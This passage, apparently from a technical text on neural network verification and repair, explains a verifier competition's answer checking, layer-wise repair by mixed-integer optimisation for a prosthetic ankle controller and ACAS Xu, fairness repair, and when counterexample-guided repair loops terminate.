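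The Cersyve networks are safety certificates for control systems, which indicate the states from which a system can stay safe. Each network includes the system's motion, controller and safety constraint. The queries check that certified states satisfy the safety constraint and that a system in a certified state remains in certified states. They cover the whole bounded state space, which has two to six dimensions. Half the queries had counterexamples.

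**LSNC-ReLU** checks the stability of a neural network controller for a simulated quadrotor drone. Its conditions have the form c1 < V(x) < c2, where V is itself a neural network, so they can't be applied by simply narrowing the range of an input, as the ankle's condition can. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each produced 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, while no other tool proved anything. Their results were equal even though the α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, which might therefore favour their methods.

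The explicit if-then rules for aircraft components were much easier to check. Their conditions are ranges of inputs. Seven tools solved all 62 queries in the benchmark that contains these rules, which also includes robustness and monotonicity rules.

SuperSimple shows how much splitting contributes. It is a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples with gradient descent and then computes bounds, but never splits. It solved 1,551 of the regular queries, or 46%, compared with 94% for α,β-CROWN. On Cersyve it found all six counterexamples but produced no proofs.

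### Checking the answers

The organisers checked each counterexample by running the network on it with a fixed version of the standard ONNX software, and ignored the output that the tool had reported. To see how the 2026 tolerance rules work, suppose a tool reports a counterexample to the ankle rule, for which the output must be strictly between 1 and 3:

- If the thigh angle in the input is -2.00001, the counterexample is invalid whatever the output is.
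- If the input is valid and the network outputs 1.00002, the counterexample is correct. Any tool that reported a proof loses 150 points.
- If the network outputs 0.99995, the miss is within the tolerance of 0.0001, so the tool earns its 10 points and a tool that reported a proof keeps its points too.
- If the network outputs 0.9995, the miss is too large and the answer counts as wrong.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't remove the problem completely. The reference software also rounds its results, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may pass on one computer and fail on another.

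Agate gave 955 wrong answers, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. These totals include invalid counterexamples and false proofs.

A false proof is harder to detect. The competition treats a proof as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, samples many inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports that a rule holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, yet the competition counted 115 of them as correct proofs on ACAS Xu, where other tools had found real proofs. On a benchmark of image generators, two of its answers were wrong.

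The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that separate software can check. Until then, an engineer who needs to rely on a proof can run a second verifier that works differently, and test the first one on networks with known violations.

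## Repairing one layer so that the rule holds, and what tests found

A counterexample shows that a network breaks a rule, but somebody still has to fix the network. NNRepLayer, the repair method of Majd and colleagues, takes a trained network, a rule and a set of sample inputs, and looks for new weights for one layer that make the rule hold at every sample. It does this by solving one optimisation problem, which we can build in five steps:

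1. **Choose the samples.** Some are ordinary training inputs, and others are inputs for which the network breaks the rule. Each comes with a target, the output that the network originally learned to imitate. The rule may forbid the target itself. If the person's ankle was at 1.8 degrees when the thigh was at -1, the target stays at 1.8 and the solver gets as close to it as the rule and the other samples allow.
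2. **Choose what to minimise.** NNRepLayer uses the squared loss, which is the sum over all samples of the squared difference between output and target.
3. **Describe the network from the repaired layer onward.** The earlier layers don't change, so the values that enter the repaired layer are known for each sample. If they are 2 and -1, a node computes z = 2w1 - w2 + c, which is linear in the unknown weights w1 and w2 and the unknown constant c. In later layers the inputs are unknown but the weights are fixed, so the sums are still linear. Each ReLU from the repaired layer onward gets a binary variable and big-M constraints.
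4. **Impose the rule** at every sample it covers.
5. **Discourage large changes.** A variable δ must be at least as large as the change in any weight or constant in the layer, and the solver minimises the loss plus δ.

For a repair of the ankle controller's third hidden layer, the whole problem is:

> Minimise the sum of (y_n - t_n)² over all samples n, plus δ, subject to:
>
> r_n = max(0, W a_n + c) for every sample
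>
> y_n = v · r_n + d for every sample
>
> y_n ≤ 1 or y_n ≥ 3 for every sample with a thigh angle from -2 to -0.5
>
> every number in W and c stays within δ of its original value

Here a_n stands for the known outputs of the second hidden layer, t_n is the target, and v and d are the fixed weights and constant of the output layer. The solver chooses W and c. The objective is quadratic, and the constraints are linear apart from the "or"s, so the problem is an MIQP.

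Any W and c that meet the constraints make the rule hold at every sample, rounding errors aside, even if a better solution exists. We can therefore stop the solver any time after it finds its first solution and still have a valid repair.

The loss is included because small weight changes can have large effects. Changing a weight from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.09 to a sum when the input is 9, but it adds 1 when the input is 100, which may be enough to reverse a correct classification. Majd and colleagues raised this objection in 2021 to an earlier method by Goldberger and colleagues, which changed the last layer's weights as little as possible but ignored the original loss.

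### Why only one layer changes

Changing two layers at once would put products of unknown weights into the constraints. Suppose an input of 1 is multiplied by a positive weight w1, passes through a ReLU, and is multiplied by w2 in the next layer, giving an output of w1 × w2. If w2 is fixed at 2, the requirement "output ≤ 1" becomes w1 ≤ 0.5, which is linear. If both weights can change, it becomes w1 × w2 ≤ 1, which has a curved boundary. The pairs (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both satisfy it, but their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), gives an output of about 1.56.

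The permitted weights would then form a non-convex set even after the solver had chosen a case for every ReLU and every "or" in the rule. With three layers, the constraints would contain products of three unknowns.

Repairing a single layer avoids this, but it may miss a better repair that changes two layers slightly. Majd and colleagues mention promising early results from repairing several layers one after another. This keeps each problem linear, though each step must keep the changes made in the previous one.

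### A repair with two samples

We can work through a small case by hand if we leave out δ. Suppose the layer to repair is the last one, y = wh + b, with w = 1 and b = 0.5. For our two samples, the earlier layers give h = 1 and h = 2, so the outputs are 1.5 and 2.5. The rule requires each output to be at most 1 or at least 3, so both samples break it. We use the original outputs as targets.

Each sample can go to either side of the forbidden range, which gives four branches:

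| First output | Second output | Best outputs | Loss | w | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 1 | at most 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| at most 1 | at least 3 | 1 and 3 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 2 | -1 |
| at least 3 | at most 1 | 3 and 1 | 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5 | -2 | 5 |
| at least 3 | at least 3 | 3 and 3 | 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 | 0 | 3 |

The two unknowns, w and b, can produce any pair of outputs here. Since h rises by 1 between the samples, w is the second output minus the first, and b is the first output minus w. The best branch has a loss of 0.5 and gives the repaired layer y = 2h - 1.

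A branch-and-bound solver wouldn't need to examine all four branches. If it splits on the first sample, the relaxation gives a lower bound of 2.25 on the loss for the "at least 3" side, whichever option is chosen for the second sample. Once the solver has found the solution with a loss of 0.5, it can discard both branches on that side.

The example also shows the benefit of allowing "or" in a rule. If the method accepted only linear rules, we would have to choose one side for both samples. The loss would be 2.5, five times as high. Worse, w would be 0, so the layer would give the same output for every input.

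Putting δ back wouldn't change the answer. The largest change in the best branch is 1.5, from b = 0.5 to b = -1, which makes the total objective 2. The lowest total among the alternatives is 3.5.

The repaired outputs lie exactly on the edges of the forbidden range, at 1 and 3. This is common in repairs, because the targets inside the range pull the outputs towards it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that repair tools search over continuous weights and then round them. Rounding could push an output of exactly 1 just over the limit, so a repair needs the margin described earlier.

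### When repairing the last layer is enough

Majd and colleagues point out that repairing the output layer takes only a quadratic program, without binary variables, because no ReLUs follow it. This is true only if the rule is linear, as their 2021 method required. With a disjunctive rule, each sample that the rule covers needs its own binary variable to select which side of the disjunction it must satisfy, so the problem is an MIQP again. Our two samples needed two binary variables, which gave four branches.

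Repairing the last layer still takes much less computation than repairing a hidden one. With 150 samples, the ankle rule adds at most 150 binary variables. Repairing the third hidden layer adds up to 4,800 more, one for each of its 32 ReLUs at each sample, although bounds may rule out switching for some of these ReLUs.

The drawback is that the last layer has fewer parameters to adjust. In the ankle controller, it has 32 weights and a constant, compared with 1,056 parameters in the third hidden layer. Adjusting the last layer also cannot produce different outputs for two samples that have the same values in the last hidden layer.

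Suppose the ankle command may change by at most 2 degrees from one step to the next. In one sample the previous angle was 0, so the new one must be between -2 and 2. In another it was 10, so the new one must be between 8 and 12. If the values that reach the last layer are the same for both samples, the outputs will be the same too, and no last-layer weights can satisfy both limits. Changing an earlier layer might make those values differ.

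In the prosthesis experiments, Majd and colleagues found no feasible last-layer repair for a limit of this kind, nor for the conditional rule. The second failure is puzzling because setting all 32 weights and the constant to 0 would fix the ankle at 0 degrees, which is useless for walking but obeys the conditional rule at every sample. The solver should therefore have had at least one solution, unless something else ruled it out. A likely cause is the bound on weight changes that the team assumes when calculating the big-M constants.

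Repairing a hidden layer also worked better than repairing the last layer in two of the 2021 experiments, where last-layer repair was possible. One network had learned to rotate points by 45 degrees, and the repair confined its outputs to a diamond. The largest weight change was 0.76 when repairing the last layer, 0.44 for the second hidden layer and 0.39 for the first. For the robot arm that had to stay out of a worker's space, the largest change was 0.80 for the last layer and 0.58 for the hidden layer before it. In both experiments, repairing a hidden layer also left smaller prediction errors.

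### The ACAS Xu repair

Repairing only the last layer was enough to make the ACAS Xu network follow the weak-left rule. Majd and colleagues used the verification tool Marabou to find inputs that broke the rule, and these fell into two separate clusters. They replaced the "or" with a stricter linear rule, which takes six inequalities per sample and no binary variables.

Repairing each cluster separately corrected the misclassified samples in both. Weights changed by at most 0.000098 in one repair and 0.00114 in the other. The researchers gave no figures for the effect on other encounters and didn't report a proof that the repaired network obeys the rule.

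The later method could have encoded the actual rule with one binary variable, b, per sample. If b = 0, clear of conflict must score no higher than the other three, and if b = 1, weak left must. Each value of b enforces three inequalities. Encoding the three earlier clauses separately would take three binary variables per sample.

### How to measure a repair

For the prosthesis, Majd and colleagues repaired the controller with 150 samples and tested it on 2,000 others, then repeated this 50 times. They reported four averages:

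- **Repair efficacy** is the share of rule-breaking test samples that obey the rule after the repair. It can be below 100% because the guarantee covers only the 150 repair samples.
- **Introduced bugs** are test samples that obeyed the rule before the repair but break it afterwards, as a share of the test samples that were originally safe.
- **Mean absolute error** is the average difference between the repaired network's outputs and the original ones. Some of it is unavoidable, since moving an output from 1.8 to 1 already counts as an error of 0.8.
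- **Runtime** is the time the repair takes.

None of these figures means much alone. A controller that always outputs 0 degrees would have a repair efficacy of 100% on the ankle rule and introduce no bugs, and only the error would show that it had stopped working. But the average error doesn't show whether many outputs moved a little or a few moved a lot.

The team also measured how far each output was from obeying the rule, which they call the violation degree. For the ankle rule, an output of 1.8 should have a violation degree of 0.8, its distance from the nearest permitted angle. (The published definition has this backwards. It gives 0 to outputs inside the forbidden box and a positive number to those outside.)

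### The prosthesis results

All the data came from one healthy person. The team tested three rules in simulation. The first kept the ankle angle at or below 10 degrees, deliberately stricter than the limits for the real device. The second limited the change between successive angles to 2 or 1.5. The paper gives these limits in degrees per second, but its formula compares one angle with the next. For this second rule, the team added the ten previous commands to the network's inputs. The third was the conditional rule about thigh and ankle angles.

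The tests compared NNRepLayer with three alternatives. Fine-tuning continued training the network at a low learning rate, starting with the top layer, on the rule-breaking samples, which had been labelled by hand with outputs that obeyed the rule. Retraining used the same labels but trained a new network from scratch on the full training data. Both continued until every rule-breaking repair sample obeyed the rule. The third alternative, REASSURE, adds patches that change the output in particular regions of the input space. Fu and Li presented it in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021).

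| Rule | Method | Repair efficacy | Introduced bugs | Mean absolute error | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | NNRepLayer | 99 ± 1% | 0.09 ± 0.20% | 1.4 ± 0.11 | 233 ± 159 s |
| | Fine-tuning | 97 ± 4% | 0.95 ± 0.45% | 1.2 ± 0.03 | 25 ± 13 s |
| | Retraining | 98 ± 3% | 0.65 ± 0.40% | 1.4 ± 0.08 | 127 ± 30 s |
| | REASSURE | 97 ± 1% | 0% | 2.3 ± 0.78 | 14 ± 1 s |
| Rate limit | NNRepLayer | 98 ± 1% | 0.19 ± 0.18% | 0.5 ± 0.03 | 112 ± 122 s |
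| | Fine-tuning | 88 ± 2% | 2.47 ± 0.49% | 0.6 ± 0.03 | 8 ± 2 s |
| | Retraining | 98 ± 1% | 0.28 ± 0.32% | 0.5 ± 0.04 | 101 ± 1 s |
| | REASSURE | 19 ± 4% | 85 ± 5% | 0.6 ± 0.03 | 30 ± 8 s |
| Conditional | NNRepLayer | 93 ± 2% | 0.11 ± 0.26% | 0.35 ± 0.07 | 480 ± 110 s |
| | Fine-tuning | 72 ± 5% | 0.27 ± 0.25% | 0.7 ± 0.10 | 18 ± 3 s |
| | Retraining | 76 ± 2% | 0.12 ± 0.35% | 0.31 ± 0.03 | 180 ± 2 s |
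| | REASSURE | infeasible | infeasible | infeasible | infeasible |

For the upper limit and the rate limit, retraining did almost as well as NNRepLayer and took less time. NNRepLayer had a clear advantage on the conditional rule, where it left 7 out of every 100 rule-breaking test samples uncorrected, compared with 24 for retraining and 28 for fine-tuning. These differences are large compared with the variation between runs.

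The other measures for the conditional rule are less decisive. The methods introduced too few bugs to show a clear difference between them, given the variation. Retraining stayed slightly closer to the original outputs than NNRepLayer, while fine-tuning had about twice the error of either. NNRepLayer took eight minutes on average, which is acceptable for a repair done once before a patient uses the device. Retraining took three minutes on average and fine-tuning 18 seconds.

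Majd and colleagues write that efficacy on the conditional rule dropped by almost 30% with fine-tuning and retraining, but their table shows smaller gaps of 21 and 17 percentage points. Even compared with its own result on the upper limit, fine-tuning dropped only 25 points, from 97% to 72%.

The paper doesn't explain why this rule was so much harder for the two training methods. The labels may be part of the reason, because someone has to choose a side of the forbidden range for each sample before training. Suppose the last layer is again y = h + 0.5, with samples at h = 0, 1.4, 1.6 and 3, and the rule covers only the middle two. Their outputs are 1.9 and 2.1, so the nearest permitted labels are 1 and 3. A line that fits both labels has a slope of 10. It would change the outputs at h = 0 and h = 3 from 0.5 and 3.5 to -13 and 17, for a total loss of 366. A solver that compares the branches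 would move both middle outputs to the same side, for a total loss of 4.8.

A full network is more flexible than a straight line, but it would still have to learn a sharp change in output between two very similar inputs. It might fit the labelled samples but get the inputs around them wrong.

### Why other repair methods could not take the rule

REASSURE could not handle the conditional rule, although Majd and colleagues contacted its developers to make sure they were using it correctly. It also failed on the rate limit, where it made 85% of the previously safe samples unsafe. It met the upper limit well and introduced no bugs there, but it produced very large commands in some of the repaired regions.

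Majd and colleagues also tried the method from *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021). The code returned an error, which they attribute to its restriction to networks with one or two inputs. They add that the method is unsuitable for controlling a robot because it can make a network's output jump between neighbouring inputs.

Even without these problems, the method would not have suited the ankle rule, because the rule's permitted outputs don't form a convex region. A typical specification for the method is that for every x from 0.5 to 1.5, the output must be between -0.8 and -0.4. The method splits the input region into pieces on which the network is linear, then corrects the network at the corners of each piece. This is enough when the permitted region is convex, because if all the corners of a piece land inside it, so does everything between them. Under the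 ankle rule, two corners could land on opposite sides of the forbidden range, and a point between them could land inside it.

### The walking trial

The team tested the controllers repaired to meet the angle and rate limits on a real prosthesis, but tested the conditional rule only in simulation. The person from the original recordings wore an ankle bypass, a carbon-fibre structure that attaches a prosthetic ankle to a healthy leg, and walked for 10 minutes. The angle limits were -14 and 24 degrees, and the rate limit was 2.

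The device was heavy and sat off the leg's natural axis, so the person walked more slowly and less symmetrically than in the training data. Both rules still held, even for inputs far from any repair sample. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one able-bodied person. It also provides little evidence about the conditional rule, which had the lowest efficacy in simulation and is the only one of the three whose permitted region has a hole.

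### Newer repair methods

The results above date from 2021 to 2023. A more recent method, ProF, also accepts an "or" and gives a stronger guarantee. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, use it to repair classifiers that treat similar people differently, for example by predicting a different income for two people who differ only in gender. The classifier gives a positive answer if its score is at least 0 and a negative one otherwise. For each person in the repair set, the rule is:

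> the lowest score among all similar people is at least 0, or the highest is below 0.

Either answer is acceptable as long as everyone in the group gets the same one. The solver chooses between the two answers using one binary variable per group and big-M constraints. Unlike NNRepLayer, ProF guarantees the rule for every possible input in each group, not only at the recorded sample.

ProF works in two stages. It first uses gradient descent to adjust the hidden layers so that similar people produce similar values at the last layer. This makes the second stage easier but does not guarantee that the network satisfies the rule. ProF then calculates bounds on those values and solves a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) to find the smallest change to the last layer that satisfies the rule for every group.

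In an example from the paper, the score is 1 - 0.1h1 - 0.1h2, and h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 14 for everyone in the group, so the score could be as low as 1 - 1.4 - 1.4 = -1.8. Changing both weights from -0.1 to about -0.036 raises this minimum to 0, so the whole group gets a positive answer.

This changes the weights more than necessary, because h1 and h2 cannot both be 14 for the same person. ProF therefore uses linear bounds that relate h1 and h2 to the network's inputs. In the example, these bounds show that h1 + h2 is at most 19.6 instead of 28, so weights of about -0.051 are enough.

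The last layer's weights and the values they multiply are now both unknown, and a MILP cannot directly contain their products. Ma and colleagues remove the products with linear programming duality. For fixed weights, finding the lowest score is a linear program, and every linear minimisation program has a matching maximisation program with the same optimal value. The matching program does not multiply the weights by another unknown, so it fits into the MILP.

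Ma and colleagues tested ProF on four datasets about income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending, with 100 people in each repair set. The original classifiers treated 9.2% of the repair set unfairly on average, and the repair reduced this to 0, as guaranteed. Across the full datasets, ProF reduced the rate from 10.6% to 0.4%, while the best other method reduced it to 3.0%. Accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points, and a repair took 18 seconds on average.

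The same constraint would suit the ankle controller. It would require that, within a small box of sensor readings around each sample, the highest output is at most 1 or the lowest is at least 3. This would be no stricter than applying the rule to the whole box, because the output would already have to stay on one side of the forbidden range. But Ma and colleagues tested ProF only on classifiers. A controller would also need a term in the objective that keeps its outputs close to the original ones, as in NNRepLayer.

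Other recent repair methods address different kinds of requirements. *WARP* (2026) repairs an inner layer of a language model by solving a series of quadratic programs, each of which approximates the rest of the network as linear. The constraints contain no "or" because they only require the right answer to beat the alternatives by a margin. They also protect a set of answers that were already correct, which NNRepLayer does only through its loss. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods based on constraint solving often scale poorly to larger networks. Its method identifies the neurons that contribute most to a fault and searches for better weights by trial and error, but does not guarantee that any rule holds.

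*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) handles rules with several separate permitted regions, but it enforces them by adding a layer that corrects the output rather than by repairing the weights.

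## Why a rule can hold at every sample and fail in between

NNRepLayer guarantees the rule only at the samples given to the solver. Majd and colleagues therefore advise engineers to choose samples that represent the variety of inputs the device will receive. REASSURE's guarantee is somewhat wider, because it covers every input in the same linear region as a repaired sample.

The two-sample repair shows how narrow the guarantee can be. The samples were h = 1 and h = 2, the output had to be at most 1 or at least 3, and the best repair was y = 2h - 1. This gives 1 and 3 at the samples, but at h = 1.5 it gives 2, in the middle of the forbidden range. The output breaks the rule at every h strictly between 1 and 2. The repair fixed none of these violations, since the original layer, y = h + 0.5, also broke the rule at all those values.

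This was the optimal solution, so a better solver wouldn't have helped. Putting both outputs on the same side would have given a layer that obeys the rule for every h, but with a loss of 2.5 instead of 0.5.

### A continuous network has to stay on one side

A network built from weighted sums and ReLUs is continuous because those operations are. It therefore maps a connected region of inputs, one that is all in one piece, to a connected set of outputs. If the output is a single number, that set is an unbroken range.

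For the ankle controller, the inputs with a thigh angle from -2 to -0.5 degrees form a box. A network that obeys the rule throughout this box must keep its output on one side of the forbidden range.

But the solver chooses a side separately for each sample. If it chooses different sides for two samples in the box, the repaired network must break the rule somewhere between them, whatever the weights are.

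A steeper network only makes the failing stretch narrower. If the output changes by at most L per unit of input, crossing from 1 to 3 takes a distance of at least 2/L. Two ReLUs are enough to make the crossing as steep as we like:

> y = 1 + 2n · max(0, t + 1/n) - 2n · max(0, t)

This function is 1 up to t = -1/n and 3 from t = 0 onwards. With n = 10, it crosses the forbidden range over a distance of 0.1, using weights of 20. With n = 1,000, the distance is 0.001 and the weights are 2,000. No finite weights produce a jump, but such pairs of neurons approach one as their weights grow without limit, as Martinet and Bungert (2026) describe in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*.

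A continuous network can still produce outputs on both sides of the forbidden range. The inputs that lead to one kind of output can form several separate regions, a possibility that *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) examines for classifiers. But the ankle network's output has to cross the forbidden range somewhere between inputs that put it on opposite sides, and the rule permits this only where its condition is false.

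This could be a problem for the prosthesis. The thigh passes through the range from -2 to -0.5 twice in each stride, once swinging forward and once swinging back. Suppose the wearer's ankle is naturally below 1 degree on one pass and above 3 on the other. The network receives very different inputs on the two passes because the thigh's angular velocity has opposite signs, but both sets of inputs lie in the same box. A repaired network that matches the wearer's ankle on both passes must therefore break the rule at some input between them, perhaps one where the thigh is barely moving. That input might never occur in an ordinary stride, but it might if the wearer stops halfway through a step.

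Such crossings may account for some of the 7% of rule-breaking test samples that NNRepLayer left uncorrected under the conditional rule. It left only 1% or 2% uncorrected under the other two rules, which allow one continuous range of ankle angles for any input. Those rules are easier to satisfy between samples because if two samples lie in the same linear piece of the network and obey an upper limit, every point between them obeys it too.

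### When the permitted outputs are connected

The ACAS Xu rule φ2 is also a disjunction, but a network can move from one disjunct to another without breaking it. In the version of Leino and colleagues, at least one of the scores y1 to y4 must be lower than y0, the score for clear of conflict. Suppose two samples have these scores, in order from y0 to y4:

- Sample A: 5, 4, 8, 8, 8
- Sample B: 5, 8, 4, 8, 8

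A obeys the rule because y1 is lower than y0, and B obeys it because y2 is. Between A and B, y2 can first fall to 4 and then y1 can rise to 8. At least one of the two scores stays below 5 throughout, so a continuous network can obey the rule all the way from A to B.

The network might still violate the rule between A and B. Halfway along a straight line between them, the scores are 5, 6, 6, 8 and 8, and clear of conflict has the lowest. As in the ankle example, the guarantee covers only the samples. Here, though, adding the midpoint to the repair samples can fix the problem without forcing A and B to satisfy the same disjunct.

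### Where "then" meets "else"

A continuous network also can't obey a rule that requires its output to jump at the edge of a condition. An example is the rule "if the thigh angle is at most 0, the ankle must be at most 1, else it must be at least 3". The rule doesn't contradict itself, since every thigh angle has permitted ankle angles, but the output would have to jump from 1 or less to 3 or more as the thigh angle rises above 0.

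Leino and colleagues' two conflicting rules, which require y0 < y1 up to x = 0.5 and y1 < y0 from there on, have the same problem. Changing the second condition to x > 0.5 removes the contradiction at x = 0.5, but a continuous network still can't satisfy both rules. If y1 exceeds y0 by 0.2 at x = 0.5, it still does just above 0.5, where the second rule requires the opposite. Allowing the scores to be equal would solve this, because the network could make them equal at x = 0.5.

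We can check for this kind of conflict before repairing the network. At each point on the boundary, some output must satisfy both the "then" part and the "else" part, with every "<" relaxed to "≤". Any output up to 1 satisfies both "at most 1" and "at most 24", but no output satisfies both "at most 1" and "at least 3".

The solver may report a successful repair even if the rule fails between samples. For example, if the samples nearest the boundary have thigh angles of -0.1 and 0.1, the solver can set the output to 1 at one sample and 3 at the other.

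### Choosing a side in advance

The most direct fix is to pick one side of the forbidden range for each connected region of inputs. If we pick the lower side for the ankle, the rule becomes "y ≤ 1" at every sample it covers, which is linear and needs no binary variables. However, the network then fits the data less well, as in the two-sample example, and the wearer could get an unnatural ankle angle on one of the two passes.

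We don't have to guess which side is better. All the samples in a region can share one binary variable b:

> y_n ≤ 1 + 19b and y_n ≥ 3 - 13(1 - b) for every sample n that the rule covers

The solver then compares the two sides for the region as a whole. With 150 covered samples, this replaces 150 binary variables with one. ProF likewise uses one variable for each group of similar people.

Choosing one side removes the unavoidable failure, but the guarantee still covers only the samples. If the samples form a fine enough grid, requiring the rule to hold with a margin at each one can extend the guarantee to the whole region. For example, suppose a network's output changes by at most 2 per unit of input and the samples are 0.1 apart. Every input is then within 0.05 of a sample, so an output of at most 0.9 at every sample guarantees an output of at most 1 everywhere. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic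 Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, uses this principle to prove that a system's trajectories draw closer together.

Grids are practical only for networks with very few inputs. Suppose that every input lies between -1 and 1, the output changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, and the rule holds with 0.1 to spare. By Preciado's formula, these grids are sufficient:

| Number of inputs | Points along each axis | Points in total |
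|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143 | 20,449 |
| 5 (ACAS Xu) | 225 | about 577 billion |
| 40 (ankle controller) | 634 | about 10^112 |

In a repair, the limit on how fast the output can change also depends on the new weights, so we would have to bound those first.

### Leaving a gap, or allowing a jump

If one side is wrong for part of the region, we can split the region and leave a gap where the network's output can cross the forbidden range. For the ankle, we could apply the rule only when the thigh is moving at 20 degrees per second or more in either direction. This splits the box into two, one for each direction, and each can have its own binary variable. If the ankle angle changes by 0.1 degrees for each degree per second of thigh velocity, crossing the forbidden range takes a velocity change of 20 degrees per second, half the width of the gap.

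With this gap, the rule no longer protects a wearer whose thigh is moving slowly. A gap is therefore suitable only where forbidden outputs do no harm or something else prevents them. A gap also works at the edge of a condition. In the example from Leino and colleagues, we could apply the second rule only from x = 0.6.

A discontinuous network can avoid this gap because it can jump from 1 to 3 without producing the values between them. Majd and colleagues reject such networks for robot control. A jump of 2 degrees between successive commands would break the stricter of their two rate limits, which allowed a change of 1.5 degrees.

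### Repeating repair and verification

Another remedy is to let a verifier find the inputs that the samples missed. Majd and colleagues propose this in their supplementary material:

1. Repair the network at the current samples.
2. Run a sound verifier over the whole region that the rule covers.
3. If it finds counterexamples, use them as repair samples and return to step 1. If it proves the rule, stop.

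Their soundness theorem is that if the loop terminates, the repaired network obeys the rule throughout the region. This follows from step 3, since the loop stops only when a sound verifier has proved the rule. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the loop will terminate, and the reported tests used NNRepLayer without the loop. The verifier may also time out, which leaves neither a proof nor a new sample.

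The published algorithm replaces old counterexamples with new ones, so it could cycle. Suppose the two-sample problem keeps both samples in the loss but imposes the rule only at the latest counterexample. With the rule imposed at h = 1, the best outputs are 1 and 2.5, so the second sample breaks the rule. With the rule imposed at h = 2, the best outputs are 1.5 and 3, so the first sample breaks it. If the verifier keeps returning these two inputs, the loop alternates between the two repairs forever. The loop in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) avoids this by keeping every counterexample it has found.

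With both samples kept, the repair is y = 2h - 1 again. The input that breaks the rule by most is h = 1.5, so we add it, with its original output of 2 as the target. Because the layer's output is a straight line in h, putting the samples on different sides now gives a total squared error of at least 7.5, while an output of 1 at all three samples, or of 3 at all three, gives 3.5. The solver returns one of these two constant outputs, the verifier proves the rule, and the loop stops.

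A hidden-layer repair can bend the output, so it could keep the output at h = 1.5 on the lower side and cross to the upper side between 1.5 and 2, then between 1.75 and 2, and so on. If each counterexample halves the gap, the slope reaches 2,048 after ten rounds. The repairs then approach a jump, which no ReLU network can produce. The penalty on weight changes should eventually be lower for a one-sided repair, unless the limits on those changes leave the solver with no solution first.

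### Whether the loop terminates

Boetius and colleagues studied when a loop that keeps its counterexamples is certain to stop. The first four rows of the table are for a verifier that always returns the input that breaks the rule by the largest amount.

| Model | Rule | Certain to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Linear, on a bounded region with flat sides | Yes |
| Linear classifier or single ReLU neuron | Linear, on a box | Yes |
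| Neural network | On a bounded region | Unknown |
| Neural network | On an unbounded region | No |
| Any model, if the verifier may return any counterexample | Any | No |

For the models in the two positive results, the worst violation of a linear rule is always at a corner of the region, or the verifier can choose a worst violation that is. A region has finitely many corners, so the loop eventually runs out of new counterexamples.

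This argument fails even for a linear model if the rule contains an "or". The layer y = 2h - 1 satisfies the rule at both corners of the region from 1 to 2, but its worst violation is in the middle. These two results would therefore not cover the ankle rule even if the controller were linear.

For unbounded regions, Boetius and colleagues construct a network with one adjustable parameter θ and two outputs, max(0, -θ) and max(0, θ - x), whose sum must be at least 1 for every x. Setting θ = -1 satisfies the rule, because the first output is then 1. But the objective is to keep the first output small, so the solver chooses positive values of θ. If θ is 4, the verifier can return x = 5. The solver then raises θ to 6, the verifier returns x = 7, and both values keep increasing forever. The ACAS Xu rules and the ankle rule apply to bounded regions, where this can't happen.

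The last row matters more in practice, because most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. Suppose a model outputs θ - x, the output must be at least 0 for every x from 0 to 1, and we want the smallest θ that satisfies this rule. The answer is θ = 1, and a verifier that returned the worst violation, x = 1, would let us find it in one repair. But a verifier could also return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and continue with larger values that are all below 1/2. Each repair raises θ just enough to fix the latest counterexample, so θ never reaches 1/2.

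A margin would end this sequence. If the repair requires an output of at least 0.01 while the verifier still checks for 0, θ rises by more than 0.01 in every round, and the loop stops after at most about 100 rounds. With a margin, the loop also stops for a neural network whose inputs and weights have fixed limits, because each new set of weights must differ from every earlier one by some minimum amount, and only finitely many such sets fit within the limits. The open question in the table concerns repairs with no margin and no limits on the weights.

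The loop must also stop if the weights come from a finite grid, because each counterexample rules out at least the current weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* places repair with a finite grid and repair with continuous weights in different complexity classes. Neither argument for stopping gives a useful bound on the running time. With 8 bits per weight, the third hidden layer of the ankle controller has about 10^2543 possible settings. The loop may also stop without a repair, because the solver has proved that none exists within the limits.

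Verifiers that stop at the first counterexample have worked better in practice than in theory. Boetius and colleagues found no practical drawback to them when repairing networks for aircraft control, digit recognition, collision detection and database indexing. On the ACAS Xu and digit networks, these verifiers usually made repair faster, even though the loop often needed more rounds.

*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) still describes the loop as successful in practice but not generally guaranteed to terminate. Preciado proves termination for a similar loop only under idealised assumptions about the learner. Li and colleagues report that it is still hard to produce easily verified networks by training on counterexamples alone. They recommend adding the verifier's bounds to the training loss, so that training accounts for whole pieces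 of the region instead of single points.

Kresse and colleagues do prove termination, but for a controller that divides the possible states into finitely many cells and takes one fixed action in each, so its action can jump at the border between two cells. Their method, ReachECO, alternates between calculating which states the system can reach and changing the actions in cells that lead to danger. It ends with either a certified controller or the answer "unknown", provided that there are finitely many cells, actions and time steps, and that the solver always finds a consistent set of changes if there is one.

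In one test, a simulated car had no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three time steps. This may have been a rare failure that the samples missed, or a false alarm caused by the verifier's overestimate of where the car could go. ReachECO changed the controller's action in 39 cells, some of which the sampled runs almost never visited, and certified the new controller in 42 seconds.

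## How the cost grows and what reduces it

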